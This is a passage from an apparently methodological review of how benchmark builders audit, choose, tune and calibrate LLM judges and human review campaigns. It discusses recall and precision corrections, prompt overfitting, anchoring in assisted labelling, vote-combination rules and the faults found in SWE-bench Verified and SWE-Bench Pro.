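The table compares the audits. Recall is measured on the sample and is not corrected for the real acceptance rate. The last two figures for the IBM filter are the estimates calculated above.

| Judge | Items audited | Reviewers per item | How they settled labels | Recall | Precision | Defects among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Lee, facts | 240, half rejected | 1 | Group discussion for a few | 89.6% | 57.5% | 6.7% |
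| Cho and Lee, questions | 240, half rejected | 1 | Group discussion for a few | 83.6% | 50.8% | 10.0% |
| Singh and colleagues, BIRD pairs | 30, half rejected | Not reported | Not reported | 80% | 53% | 13% |
| Singh and colleagues, answers | 57 | Not reported | Not reported | 96.7% | 78.4% | 5% |
| Bhushan and colleagues | 100 | 3 | Majority, or a fourth expert | 71% | About 65% | About 12% |
| Gong and colleagues, two filters | 385 each | 2 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
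| He and colleagues, submissions | 400 | 3 | Majority | 84.9% | 87.8% | 6.3% |

The filters that select benchmark items have low precision, largely by design. Cho and Lee write that "excluding some valid content is preferable to retaining logically flawed questions". Singh and colleagues also see their judges' strictness as an advantage.

Strictness alone doesn't improve a benchmark, since rejecting half of all items at random would leave the defect rate unchanged. The filters here do much better than random rejection. Wherever the figures exist, rejected items were about four or more times as likely to be defective as accepted ones. We can use each pipeline's real acceptance rate to estimate the benefits and drawbacks of three of the filters.

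| Filter | Defect rate before | Defect rate after | Sound items lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Lee, facts | 29% | 7% | 26% |
| Singh and colleagues, BIRD pairs | 35% | 13% | 39% |
| Bhushan and colleagues | 28% | 12% | 15% |

Losing a quarter of the sound items matters less if the builders can easily replace them, as Cho and Lee can. They use only the three best facts from each passage, so most of the lost facts would never have become questions. They also had GPT-5 write ten versions of every question so that at least one might pass the filter. Even so, only 2,418 of 4,800 planned questions had a version that passed. Still, they could easily afford a strict filter, because model fees for the entire project came to $660, or around 28 cents per finished question. About 70% of the fees went to writing and checking questions.

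The other two teams were choosing from a fixed set, so they could not replace rejected items. Singh and colleagues probably lost about 580 sound pairs and kept about 890. A test set that is 40% smaller makes the margin of error on a model's score nearly 30% wider. Removing most of the wrong answer keys may justify that loss of precision, but the loss is still a reason to have people recheck what the judge rejected, since nearly half of the rejected pairs in the audit were sound.

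Losing sound items is more worrying if they differ from those that remain, for instance by being harder. Error counts alone don't show whether they do. In Cho and Lee's pipeline, 71% of planned one-fact questions about Wikipedia articles survived the question filter, but only 35% of four-fact questions about patents did. The model may write worse questions about patents, or the judge may reject more good ones. The audit reports the judge's errors only in total, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

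### Faults that the reviewers could miss too

All of these audits measure how often a judge disagrees with the benchmark builders' own reviewers on the builders' own items. The builders need this information to decide whether to trust a filter in their pipeline. The audits don't measure whether the reviewers were right, and some faults were hard for the reviewers to notice.

Cho and Lee's reviewers used the same rubric as the judge. Its criteria for extracted facts don't include whether the fact matches the document. For example, one fact in the benchmark is that Meta's goodwill from acquisitions in 2022 was $1,137 million. If the model had copied this as $1,173 million, the result would still be complete, useful and specific. The judge and the reviewer could both accept it, and the audit would count their agreement as a success.

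The audit by Bhushan and colleagues has a similar gap, since it didn't measure recall for wrong reference answers. Their experts could label a pair ill-formed if the question or reference answer was vague, incomplete or dependent on missing context, which doesn't cover a clear question with a clear but wrong answer. The filter was also unlikely to catch such pairs, because its prompt contained the question and answer but not the manual. The 71% is therefore recall for badly written pairs only.

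Reviewers also make ordinary mistakes, which matter most when defects are rare. Suppose Cho and Lee's reviewers wrongly flagged 3% of sound facts. Then three or four of the eight "defects" among the accepted facts would be human errors, and the true defect rate would be closer to 4% than 7%. The reviewers may also have missed some real defects. Extra reviewers help catch these mistakes, but not defects that the rubric leaves out.

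Gong and colleagues avoided this problem by having people do every task in their benchmark instead of reading it. After the two forum filters, a model turned the posts into tasks, and a third judge, GPT-5.4, discarded the weak ones and scored the remaining 2,301. Two authors then independently wrote solutions to the tasks, starting with the highest-scoring ones. They needed 1,247 tasks to get 1,000 usable ones, so they discarded about 20% of the tasks the judge had rated most highly, and they repaired others. Some tasks failed only because a careful solution turned out to be no faster than a naive one, which was not the judge's mistake. Others had ambiguous instructions, which the judge was supposed to catch and which are much harder to overlook when writing a program that follows them.

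## Comparisons used to choose and tune a judge

Human labels also help a builder choose and tune a judge. If several candidate models assess the same labelled items, the builder can see which one agrees best with people. The builder can then use that model's remaining disagreements with the labels to find problems in its prompt.

Published rankings of judges are a poor substitute for labelling one's own items. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judge models' ranks shifted by up to 14 places between benchmarks.

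### Ranking candidates against people

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) needed a judge to score open-ended answers in *ELBench*, a benchmark of how well language models teach. They sampled 300 answers, 100 from each of three types of task. Three experts scored each answer independently, and the median became the human label. Five candidate models then scored the same answers with the same prompt.

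Agreement was measured with quadratic weighted kappa, which suits scores on a scale because it weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. On a five-point scale, quadratic weighting penalises a judge that gives 2 where the experts gave 5 nine times as heavily as one that gives 4.

| Rater | Safe redirection | Basic teaching | Educational judgment | Mean |
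|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.792 | 0.825 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 0.816 | 0.812 | 0.765 | 0.798 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.784 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.791 | 0.784 | 0.742 | 0.772 |
| Llama-4 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.718 | 0.751 |
| One expert against another | 0.884 | 0.862 | 0.821 | 0.856 |

The five candidates differ only slightly, but they finished in the same order on all three types of task. If they were equally good, that would happen about once in 14,400 tries, so the ranking is very unlikely to be luck.

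A judge could score above the human-human figure of 0.856, which Jiang and colleagues treat as a ceiling. That figure compares one expert with another, while the judges are compared with the median of three experts' scores, which is steadier than any one expert's score. A model as reliable as an expert should therefore score above 0.856, so Qwen3.6 falls short of expert performance by more than the reported gap of 0.03. A fairer comparison would leave out one expert at a time and compare both that expert and the judge with the combined score of the other two.

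*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that generates test scenarios for a chosen behaviour, such as sabotage, and has a judge model score each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The team scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 judge models with these scores using Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two raters rank the items. Claude Opus 4.1 (0.86) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.75), both also made by Anthropic, had the highest correlations.

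A rank correlation doesn't show whether a judge's scores are too high or too low. This matters for Bloom because it reports the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the two extremes. They also had judges score the same transcripts five times, and GPT-5's scores varied much more than the Claude models' did. A filter that varied so much would keep or drop borderline items partly by chance.

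The Bloom team also acknowledges that the two winners probably did best partly because, while building Bloom, the team had repeatedly corrected the judge's prompts after reading those models' mistakes. The comparison is a good reason to use Opus 4.1 with Bloom's prompts, but it is weaker evidence that Opus 4.1 is the best judge, since another model might do as well with prompts corrected for its own mistakes. With 40 transcripts, the winner's true correlation could also plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.93, and the runner-up's from 0.57 to 0.86.

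### Labelling the disagreements

The most efficient way to choose between two judges is to label the items on which they disagree. Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) did this in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, a study of how compressing a language model affects its answers to financial questions. Their judge had to decide whether a free-form answer matched the reference, for example by recognising that 0.146 and 14.6% are the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. One author labelled those 252 answers and another 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing either judge's verdicts.

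With two possible verdicts, exactly one judge is right in each disagreement, so every label on a disagreement favours one judge over the other, which a label on an agreement can't do. A random sample of 504 answers would have contained only about 42 disagreements. The author sided with DeepSeek about three times in five. Among 42 disagreements, that would be a split of 25 to 17, which could easily be luck, but a split of roughly 150 to 100 is much harder to explain by luck.

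The results then need correcting, as with Cho and Lee's half-rejected samples, because disagreements make up half of the labels but only 8.4% of the answers. Pooling the labels makes both judges look much worse than they are. Reweighting multiplies the accuracy in each group by that group's share of all answers and adds the results. The 94% in the table is inferred from the published totals.

| | Disagreements | Agreements | All labels pooled | Reweighted |
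|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 3,000 answers | 8.4% | 91.6% | | |
| DeepSeek matches the person | About 60% | About 94% | About 77% | 91.4% |
| Claude matches the person | About 40% | About 94% | About 67% | 90.0% |

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that such an estimate is valid if the labelled items in each group are a random sample of that group. The groups can be chosen in any convenient way.

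The labels on agreements also show mistakes that the two judges share. The author disagreed with both judges on about 6% of these answers, which would be roughly 150 of the 2,748. DeepSeek therefore shared more than half of its mistakes with Claude. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only about 26. Some of the 150 may be the author's own mistakes. Labelling only the disagreements, or combining the two judges instead of choosing one, would have missed all the shared mistakes.

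Evaluating a single judge only on suspicious items can be just as misleading. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.04 on 234 items the judge had flagged, but 0.42 on 200 random ones. The low figure is partly a result of how the sample was selected, because kappa can't be far above zero when a judge gives nearly every item in the sample the same verdict.

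Ye and colleagues' two judges were almost equally accurate, but DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the author accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that the author rejected. Using Claude instead of DeepSeek raised the tested models' scores by 4 to 15 points but didn't reverse any of the significant differences between compression setups. Ye and colleagues chose DeepSeek, partly because it was less likely to credit borderline answers. If a judge were used to filter benchmark items, the direction of its errors would matter more than the 1.4-point difference in accuracy, because a lenient judge leaves defects in the benchmark. The choice is harder when reviewers disagree on principle about what is acceptable, because there is no single standard for a judge to match.

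### Tuning the prompt

Builders usually improve a judge in a loop. They run it on labelled items, read the cases where its verdict differs from the human label, revise the criteria and run it again. In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) automated this loop at Meta for judges that review code written by AI agents. For each disagreement, a language model reads the judge's reasoning alongside the correct label and proposes changes to the prompt. Every new reason to reject must come with a new reason to accept, because the judge could otherwise drift towards rejecting everything.

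The study divided 297 coding tasks into 127 for finding disagreements, 85 for choosing the best version of the prompt and 85 for the final test. The labels came from running tests on the code, not from people. On the final 85 tasks, the tuned prompt raised the judge's agreement with these labels from 0.36 to 0.60 on Scott's π, a close relative of Cohen's kappa. Recall for defective code rose from 50% to 64% and precision from 42% to 68%. Only 13 of the 85 tasks had defects, so the judge caught about two more than before. Lowering its threshold for rejection would have raised recall about as much, but would have produced four times as many false rejects as the tuned prompt did.

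Tuning can't make up for missing information. If people label items using information that the judge lacks, tuning on their labels trains it to guess. The judge in that experiment could compare the agent's code with a reference solution. Without the reference, the tuned judge caught only 5 of 13 defects in the set used for choosing the prompt. Engineers with the same limited view did no better. Two teams reviewed 25 pieces of defective code whose faults seemed invisible without the tests. One team failed to mark 23 of them as incorrect, and the other failed to mark 22. The Dr-CiK judge that checks distractors without seeing the measurements may have the same problem.

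Random variation between runs can also look like an improvement in the judge. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes about 50 revisions of a judge's prompt, which raised its kappa from 0.37 to 0.55. But kappa could differ by about 0.13 between runs of the same prompt, so the team tested one change at a time and ignored small movements. They also rejected edits that led the judge to the right verdict for the wrong reason. They could spot these only by reading the judge's reasoning alongside the reviewers' notes.

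Revising a rubric without human input doesn't seem to bring judges closer to human judgments. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a language model clarified the wording of the criteria on which a panel of judges disagreed most, without any human labels. The judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people than before. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) warns that when a model revises the rubric for grading models of its own family, the rubric can drift towards what that family already rates highly.

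Trying another model is often worthwhile before rewriting the prompt many times. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, a Qwen model reached a kappa of 0.72, and GPT-4o mini scored lower with each of four prompts.

### Fitting the calibration set

The best judge's score in a comparison tends to overstate its accuracy, as does a prompt's score on the labels used to tune it. Suppose 11 judges are all 85% accurate, make independent errors and each assess 40 items. On average they get 34 right, but the best of them will get about 37 right by luck and appear to be 93% accurate. A builder who reports that score overstates the judge's accuracy by 8 points, even though every label is correct. With 400 items, the best judge would appear to be about 88% accurate.

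The example has as many judges and items as the Bloom comparison, but the exaggeration there was probably smaller, because some judges really are better than others and different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that language models labelling online comments agreed more with each other than with human annotators. When judges get the same items wrong, their scores rise and fall together, so the luckiest has less of a lead. If the correlation between the judges' errors were 0.5, the best of the 11 would appear to be about 91% accurate, and if all their errors were identical, no judge would lead by luck.

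Each prompt revision is another candidate, so a long tuning loop carries the same risk. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and recommends evaluating the winner on data not used in the search. For a judge, that means a separate held-out set. If builders keep revising the prompt after seeing the held-out score, that set gradually becomes part of the calibration set.

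In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had language models turn short lists of facts, some of them deliberately false, into sentences. A judge then rated from 1 to 5 how faithful each text was to its list. The researchers labelled 540 texts and used them to tune the judge's prompt, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge. They then tried the finished prompt with several other judges on those 540 texts and on 108 held-out ones. The table gives the weighted kappa between the judges' ratings and the human labels.

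| Judge | 540 tuning texts | 108 held-out texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 |

DeepSeek did much worse on the held-out texts, but the other judges did about as well as before, so the texts don't seem to have been harder in general. Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting, which is plausible because the prompt may have picked up fixes for DeepSeek's particular mistakes on the 540 texts. Some of the drop could also be chance, since there were only 108 held-out texts.

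Unlike in Bloom, the model used for tuning came last, even on the tuning texts. Switching from DeepSeek to Kimi with the same prompt raised kappa by 0.16 on those texts and by 0.36 on the held-out ones. The choice of judge also affected the study's main result. DeepSeek rated texts based on false facts 0.18 points lower than texts based on true ones, while Kimi's difference was 0.05. With DeepSeek alone, the team might have concluded that models do noticeably worse with facts they don't believe.

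Projects divide their labels between tuning and evaluation in very different proportions. *BiasTrace* (2026) used 21 items to compare models and prompts and kept 86 for the final check. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 answers for tuning and 10 for evaluation. On those 10, the judge's alignment with people rose from 0.80 to 0.86, but ten answers are too few to show that the improvement is real. A small calibration set may lead to a mediocre choice of judge, but a large held-out set will still show how well that judge agrees with people.

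Results on a held-out set apply only to items like those in it. After Meta changed the workflow of one coding agent, Shahidi and colleagues retuned the agent's judge on more recent code, labeling each change by whether people merged or abandoned it. Agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.51 on 17 held-out changes from the current workflow, but fell from 0.50 to about zero on 16 older ones. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that a builder who replaces the generator or rewrites its prompts should label some of the new output before trusting the old judge.

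### Examples in the prompt

Builders often put a few labelled examples in the judge's prompt, which can help but can also shift verdicts in unintended ways. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) gave four small models five labelled examples for each criterion. Agreement with people rose by 5 to 12 points for three of them. The fourth model's overall agreement barely changed, because a 44-point gain on one criterion offset losses on others, including a loss of 30 points on one.

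The balance of verdicts among the examples in a judge's prompt can also matter. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested this by having Llama 3.1 8B judge whether answers to questions about videos were correct. They tried four sets of four examples, each with between one and three accepted answers. The 200 answers under review stayed the same, so only the examples could change the verdicts. On the first of two datasets, people accepted 56.5% of the answers. The last column, calculated from the published counts, treats the answers that people rejected as the defects.

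| Accepted examples, out of four | Judge accepts | False accepts | False rejects | Recall for defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 62% |
| 2 | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 54% |
| 2 (another set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 62% |
| 3 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 24% |

With three accepted examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points higher than people's on the first dataset and 19.5 points higher on the second. Three rejected examples had almost no effect on either dataset. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so accepted examples strengthen that tendency, while rejected examples must first overcome it. Their figures don't clearly support this, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of four comparisons.

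The size of the effect is also uncertain. Only one set of examples had three accepted answers, and it also had a different mix of question types. The judge was a small model that agreed poorly with people even when the examples were balanced, and stronger models may be less affected by the examples. Still, the precautions take little extra work. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the verdicts, averaging over at least four sets of examples and including a run with no examples.

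A builder whose items are mostly sound has to balance the examples in the judge's prompt deliberately. In the ClaimDB sample, people found fault with under 3% of claims. Four examples drawn at random from such a sample would all be sound about nine times in ten, leaving the prompt with no example of a rejection. Any item in the prompt also has to stay out of the held-out set, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out, because the prompt already gives the judge its label.

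### Reviewers who change their criteria

Choosing or tuning a judge against human labels assumes that the labels follow one standard. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people often work out their standard while labelling. The paper introduced EvalGen, a tool that turns a developer's grades into automatic checks, and reported how nine practitioners used it on a model that extracted well-known names from tweets. Some added criteria when they came across a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that most entries being proper nouns was enough. The paper's term for this is "criteria drift".

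If early and late labels follow different standards, a tuning loop will push the judge toward both. Reviewers can also hide the change in their standards. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an acceptable output to be consistent with earlier grades. This makes the labels look more reliable even though they no longer match what the reviewer thinks.

Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, saw the same habit in 12 practitioners, who discovered their criteria gradually as they read a model's scores. Their tool, Attune, has a language model compare items with each other and propose criteria, which the user can edit. It also tracks how well the scores match the user's labels on a set of items. In a test with eight domain experts, participants accepted the proposed criteria quickly and seldom deleted any. This saves time, but the model's criteria may then influence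 the labels meant to check it.

Judgments can shift even when the criteria are fixed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The overall rating's reliability was only 0.59, where 1 means perfect consistency. Zhang et al. also tuned an LLM evaluator to the first round of ratings and had it select new ideas for the second. The apparent improvement in the second round disappeared once they corrected for how each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed.

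Rating research ideas is much more subjective than noticing that a question refers to a missing table, so labels for plain defects should be steadier. Criteria such as "realistic" or "useful" fall in between. Builders can make labels steadier by settling the instructions on a small pilot, as in *BiasTrace*, where two of the researchers did this with 12 items. They can also have reviewers relabel some of the first items at the end, without seeing their earlier verdicts. If many verdicts change, the early labels need redoing before anyone tunes a judge on them.

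## Human review campaigns and how votes become a label

Even with stable criteria, a human label depends on what reviewers see before they vote and how the builder combines their votes. Published campaigns differ a lot on both, and one large campaign went wrong.

### What reviewers see and record

In 2024, OpenAI ran one of the best-documented review campaigns, for a coding benchmark called SWE-bench. In each SWE-bench problem, a model must change an open-source project's code to resolve a bug report or request. The model succeeds if its code passes hidden tests taken from the change that originally resolved the issue. People wrote this material, but reviewers decide which problems are fit for a benchmark in much the same way as they would for generated items.

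In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), reviewers gave each problem two severity ratings from 0 to 3, one for an unclear description and one for tests that might reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant the problem should be removed. Reviewers also estimated how long a fix would take and could describe any other major fault in their own words. Before starting, they had to pass a test drawn from 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully.

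Rating the description and the tests separately shows which part of an item is faulty, whereas a single accept-or-reject vote does not. At least one reviewer found a severe fault in the description of 38.3% of the problems and in the tests of 61.1%.

*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a similar benchmark for other programming languages, followed the same guidelines. Its reviewers had an hour of training, and an internal team checked that outsourced labels were at least 80% accurate for each language. Labels that just meet that standard are wrong for one item in five, which is a good reason to collect more than one vote per item.

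### Blind and assisted labelling

Reviewers can vote without knowing the judge's verdict (blind labelling) or see the verdict first and confirm or correct it (assisted labelling). A shared dashboard like Dr-CiK's can be used for either, depending on whether it hides the verdict until the reviewer has voted.

The *Judge Calibration* workflow in Potato, an annotation tool, is a good example of blind labelling. First, one or more judge models label each item several times. A model's most common answer becomes that model's verdict, and the share of runs that gave it becomes the model's confidence. Potato stores these results separately from the annotation data, so they can't appear on the reviewers' screen. People then label a sample, 200 items in the example settings, and the program compares the two sets of labels only afterwards.

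The example settings use a single reviewer, so a builder who wants majority labels has to set a higher number. They also stratify the sample by the judge's verdict. If rejected items end up overrepresented, recall needs the same correction as in Cho and Lee's audit.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides the best evidence on how a language model's suggestions affect human labels. In the study, 410 crowdworkers chose which themes applied to 400 excerpts from community conversations, half of them about health and COVID-19 vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw labels suggested by a language model, while others saw none.

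When reviewers of the health excerpts saw no suggestions, the majority chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed. When they saw suggestions, the majority chose 81 to 87%, whether or not the screen disclosed that the suggestions came from AI. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against the labels chosen without suggestions and 0.79 against those chosen with them, although its answers were the same in both comparisons.

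Assistance didn't save time either. Reviewers took 54 seconds per health excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, although the assisted groups had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. The assisted groups failed the comprehension checks no more often than the unassisted reviewers, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result.

Schroeder and colleagues studied crowdworkers doing a subjective task on which people agree only moderately. They didn't test experts looking for a missing table or a wrong date, who would probably be harder to sway. Some of the shift may also be real improvement, if the suggestions reminded people of themes they had missed. Even then, the labels are no longer an independent test of the model that helped produce them.

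Even modest anchoring can make a judge look more accurate than it is. Suppose 10 of 100 items are defective, and a judge catches 6 of them but also rejects 4 sound items. Its recall and precision are both 60%. If reviewers see the verdicts and adopt half of those they would otherwise have disagreed with, they label two of the missed defects sound and two of the wrongly rejected items defective. Measured against these labels, recall and precision both appear to be 80%.

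Agreement between reviewers doesn't guard against the influence of suggested labels, because all the reviewers see the same ones. In the experiment, the five reviewers unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided and 38% when those labels were already highlighted on screen.

Assistance from a model can help because people miss things, especially in long batches. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels texts by attributes of the speaker, a language model found examples that reviewers had overlooked. One was an Italian comment that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. As a compromise, the team showed reviewers the model's output only after they had made their first judgment. An expert then settled the disagreements.

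Having an expert recheck only the items where the model disagrees with the human label is a sensible way to get better labels, but the first votes should still be kept for measuring agreement. If there are just two possible verdicts, every correction moves the label towards the model, so measured agreement can only go up. Mistakes that the person and the model share are never rechecked.

*SWE-Cycle* (2026), another coding benchmark, relied more heavily on assisted review. For many of its 946 checked cases, reviewers decided whether the LLM judge or an automatic script was right. A second researcher rechecked 48 cases blind and found one discrepancy. This is encouraging, but the sample is small enough that the true discrepancy rate could be as high as about 11%.

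### Combining the votes

Suppose three reviewers each catch 80% of defects and wrongly flag 10% of sound items, and their mistakes are independent. The rule for combining their votes then greatly affects the error rates of the final label.

| An item counts as defective if | Defects caught | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At least one reviewer flags it | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| At least two flag it (simple majority) | 89.6% | 2.8% |
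| All three flag it | 51.2% | 0.1% |

The majority figures come from a short formula. If each reviewer is right with probability *p*, all three are right with probability *p*³, and exactly two are right with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The majority is therefore right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For *p* = 0.8 this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so three reviewers who are each 80% accurate produce a label that is 89.6% accurate. Five would reach 94.2%. Voting lowers accuracy when reviewers are wrong more often than right. At 40% individual accuracy, the majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time.

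Voting improves accuracy much less when reviewers misunderstand an instruction in the same way, and not at all when they share every mistake. Suppose each of three reviewers is still 80% accurate, but half of each reviewer's mistakes come from a shared misreading. All three are then wrong together on 10% of items. On the other 90%, each is right about 89% of the time and the majority about 97% of the time, so the majority is right on 86.9% of all items. Adding more reviewers with the same misreading could not raise accuracy above 90%.

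Letting one vote reject an item suits a builder who has plenty of items and wants a clean benchmark, but the resulting labels are a poor reference for testing a judge. If 100 of 1,000 items are defective, the reviewers in the table would reject 99 of the defective items and 244 sound ones under this rule. A perfect judge would reject only the 100 defective items, so its recall would be 29% against these labels, compared with 78% against majority labels. A builder can use a different rule for each purpose if the individual votes are still available.

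When reviewers rate severity on a scale, a builder can use each item's highest rating instead of counting votes. If the builder then rejects items at or above a cut-off, this is the same as letting one vote reject an item. But the rating keeps more information than a vote, so the builder can later raise the cut-off without another review.

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes majority voting as a strong baseline even against more complex statistical methods, but notes that it can discard valid minority views. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) goes further and argues that scoring a classifier against each reviewer separately is usually better.

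Some benchmarks resolve disagreements by adjudication instead of a vote. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark about gaps in descriptions of research ideas, a senior annotator reads both original annotations and the evidence, then assigns the final label. In Multi-SWE-bench, the two reviewers discuss their assessments and agree on a label. Either method can correct an oversight that a vote would have preserved, because one reviewer may have noticed a fault that the others would accept once they saw it. The risk is that the senior or more forceful person's reading becomes the label. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also points out that adjudication can settle a label without clarifying the ambiguous category that caused the dispute.

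An adjudicator may also be able to repair an item rather than just keep or drop it. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised coding benchmark, engineers ruled on 200 tasks that automated audits had flagged in the last of three repair rounds. They repaired 68, discarded 89 and left 43 unchanged. They released a repaired task only after a solution written from the edited instructions alone had passed the hidden tests.

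### How faults survived in SWE-bench Verified

The 2024 campaign is the best test of a strict voting rule because OpenAI later re-examined some of the problems that had passed. In the original review, 93 software developers covered 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three reviewers for each. OpenAI took the highest of the three severity ratings on each of two questions, so a single reviewer could remove a problem. It discarded any problem that scored 2 or more on either question or had another major fault noted.

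This eliminated 68.3% of the problems and left about 540. OpenAI built the 500-problem SWE-bench Verified by keeping as many of the problems estimated to take over an hour as it could and filling the remaining places at random. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. Scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review removed impossible problems and not just hard ones.

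OpenAI expected the rule to remove many valid problems, and it published the individual votes. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reused those votes to build a test set for automated reviewers, and its counts show how much the choice of rule mattered.

| Fault | At least one of three reviewers found it | All three found it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear description | 38.3% | 3.6% (61 problems) |
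| Tests that may reject valid solutions | 61.1% | 18.9% (321 problems) |

A simple majority would have fallen in between. The reviewers split on about 42% of the problems when they rated the tests, so any two of them disagreed about 28% of the time.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a second review, which covered the 138 of 500 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. Reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems.

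In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which isn't named in the description. A correct solution that uses a different name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs. Another 5.1% had other faults.

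The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason models fail. But if the second review was right, at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, are faulty. Some of the other 362 may well be faulty too, since a model can pass an unfair test if it has seen the answer in training. OpenAI found 31 problems that it considered almost impossible to solve from the description but that GPT-5.2 had solved.

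The 82 faulty problems probably got through because individual reviewers missed far more than a fifth of the faults or because they tended to miss the same ones. If each reviewer had independently caught 80% of faults, all three would have missed only 0.8% of them. That would be about 14 problems even if all 1,699 had been faulty.

The published votes suggest that shared misreadings were at least part of the cause. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports a second reading of the problems on which all three reviewers had agreed. The rereaders removed 148 problems whose tests the reviewers had accepted, mainly because the tests required an exact error message that the description didn't give, which is a fault under OpenAI's own criteria. About 660 problems had unanimously accepted tests, so roughly 22% of them were removed. The two rereaders couldn't agree on a few of the 148. Still, a clearer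 instruction about error messages would probably have helped more than a fourth reviewer.

In another check, Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol search all 500 problems for tests that would reject a reasonable solution. They counted a problem only if both models flagged it, which happened for 117 problems (23%). On held-out problems with known answers, this method had caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. If it wrongly flagged the same share of sound problems across the benchmark, about 100 of the 117 flags would be correct.

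Those known answers were unusually clear-cut. For instance, all three reviewers had passed the sound problems, and at least 90% of the leading coding agents had solved each one, so the two judges' accuracy on borderline problems is unknown. Aggarwal and Hu therefore also tested the flags by running code. They had a model loosen the suspect requirements and reran 2,186 failed solutions from leading agents, and 61% now passed. Looser tests let more solutions through even if the originals were fair, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% passed. The gap supports the flags, although some of the solutions that passed may still be wrong.

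### People and pipeline in the SWE-Bench Pro audit

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, after abandoning SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them, which went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and disagreements or uncertain cases received further review.

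The engineers had to form their own view from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they could see the pipeline's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark, compared with 200, or 27.4%, in the agent review. No flagged task had "not broken" as the engineers' most common label. Their judgments overlapped with the pipeline's on the type of fault in 74% of cases. They were more likely than the pipeline to report several faults in one task, and they chose tests that check too little as the main fault about twice as often.

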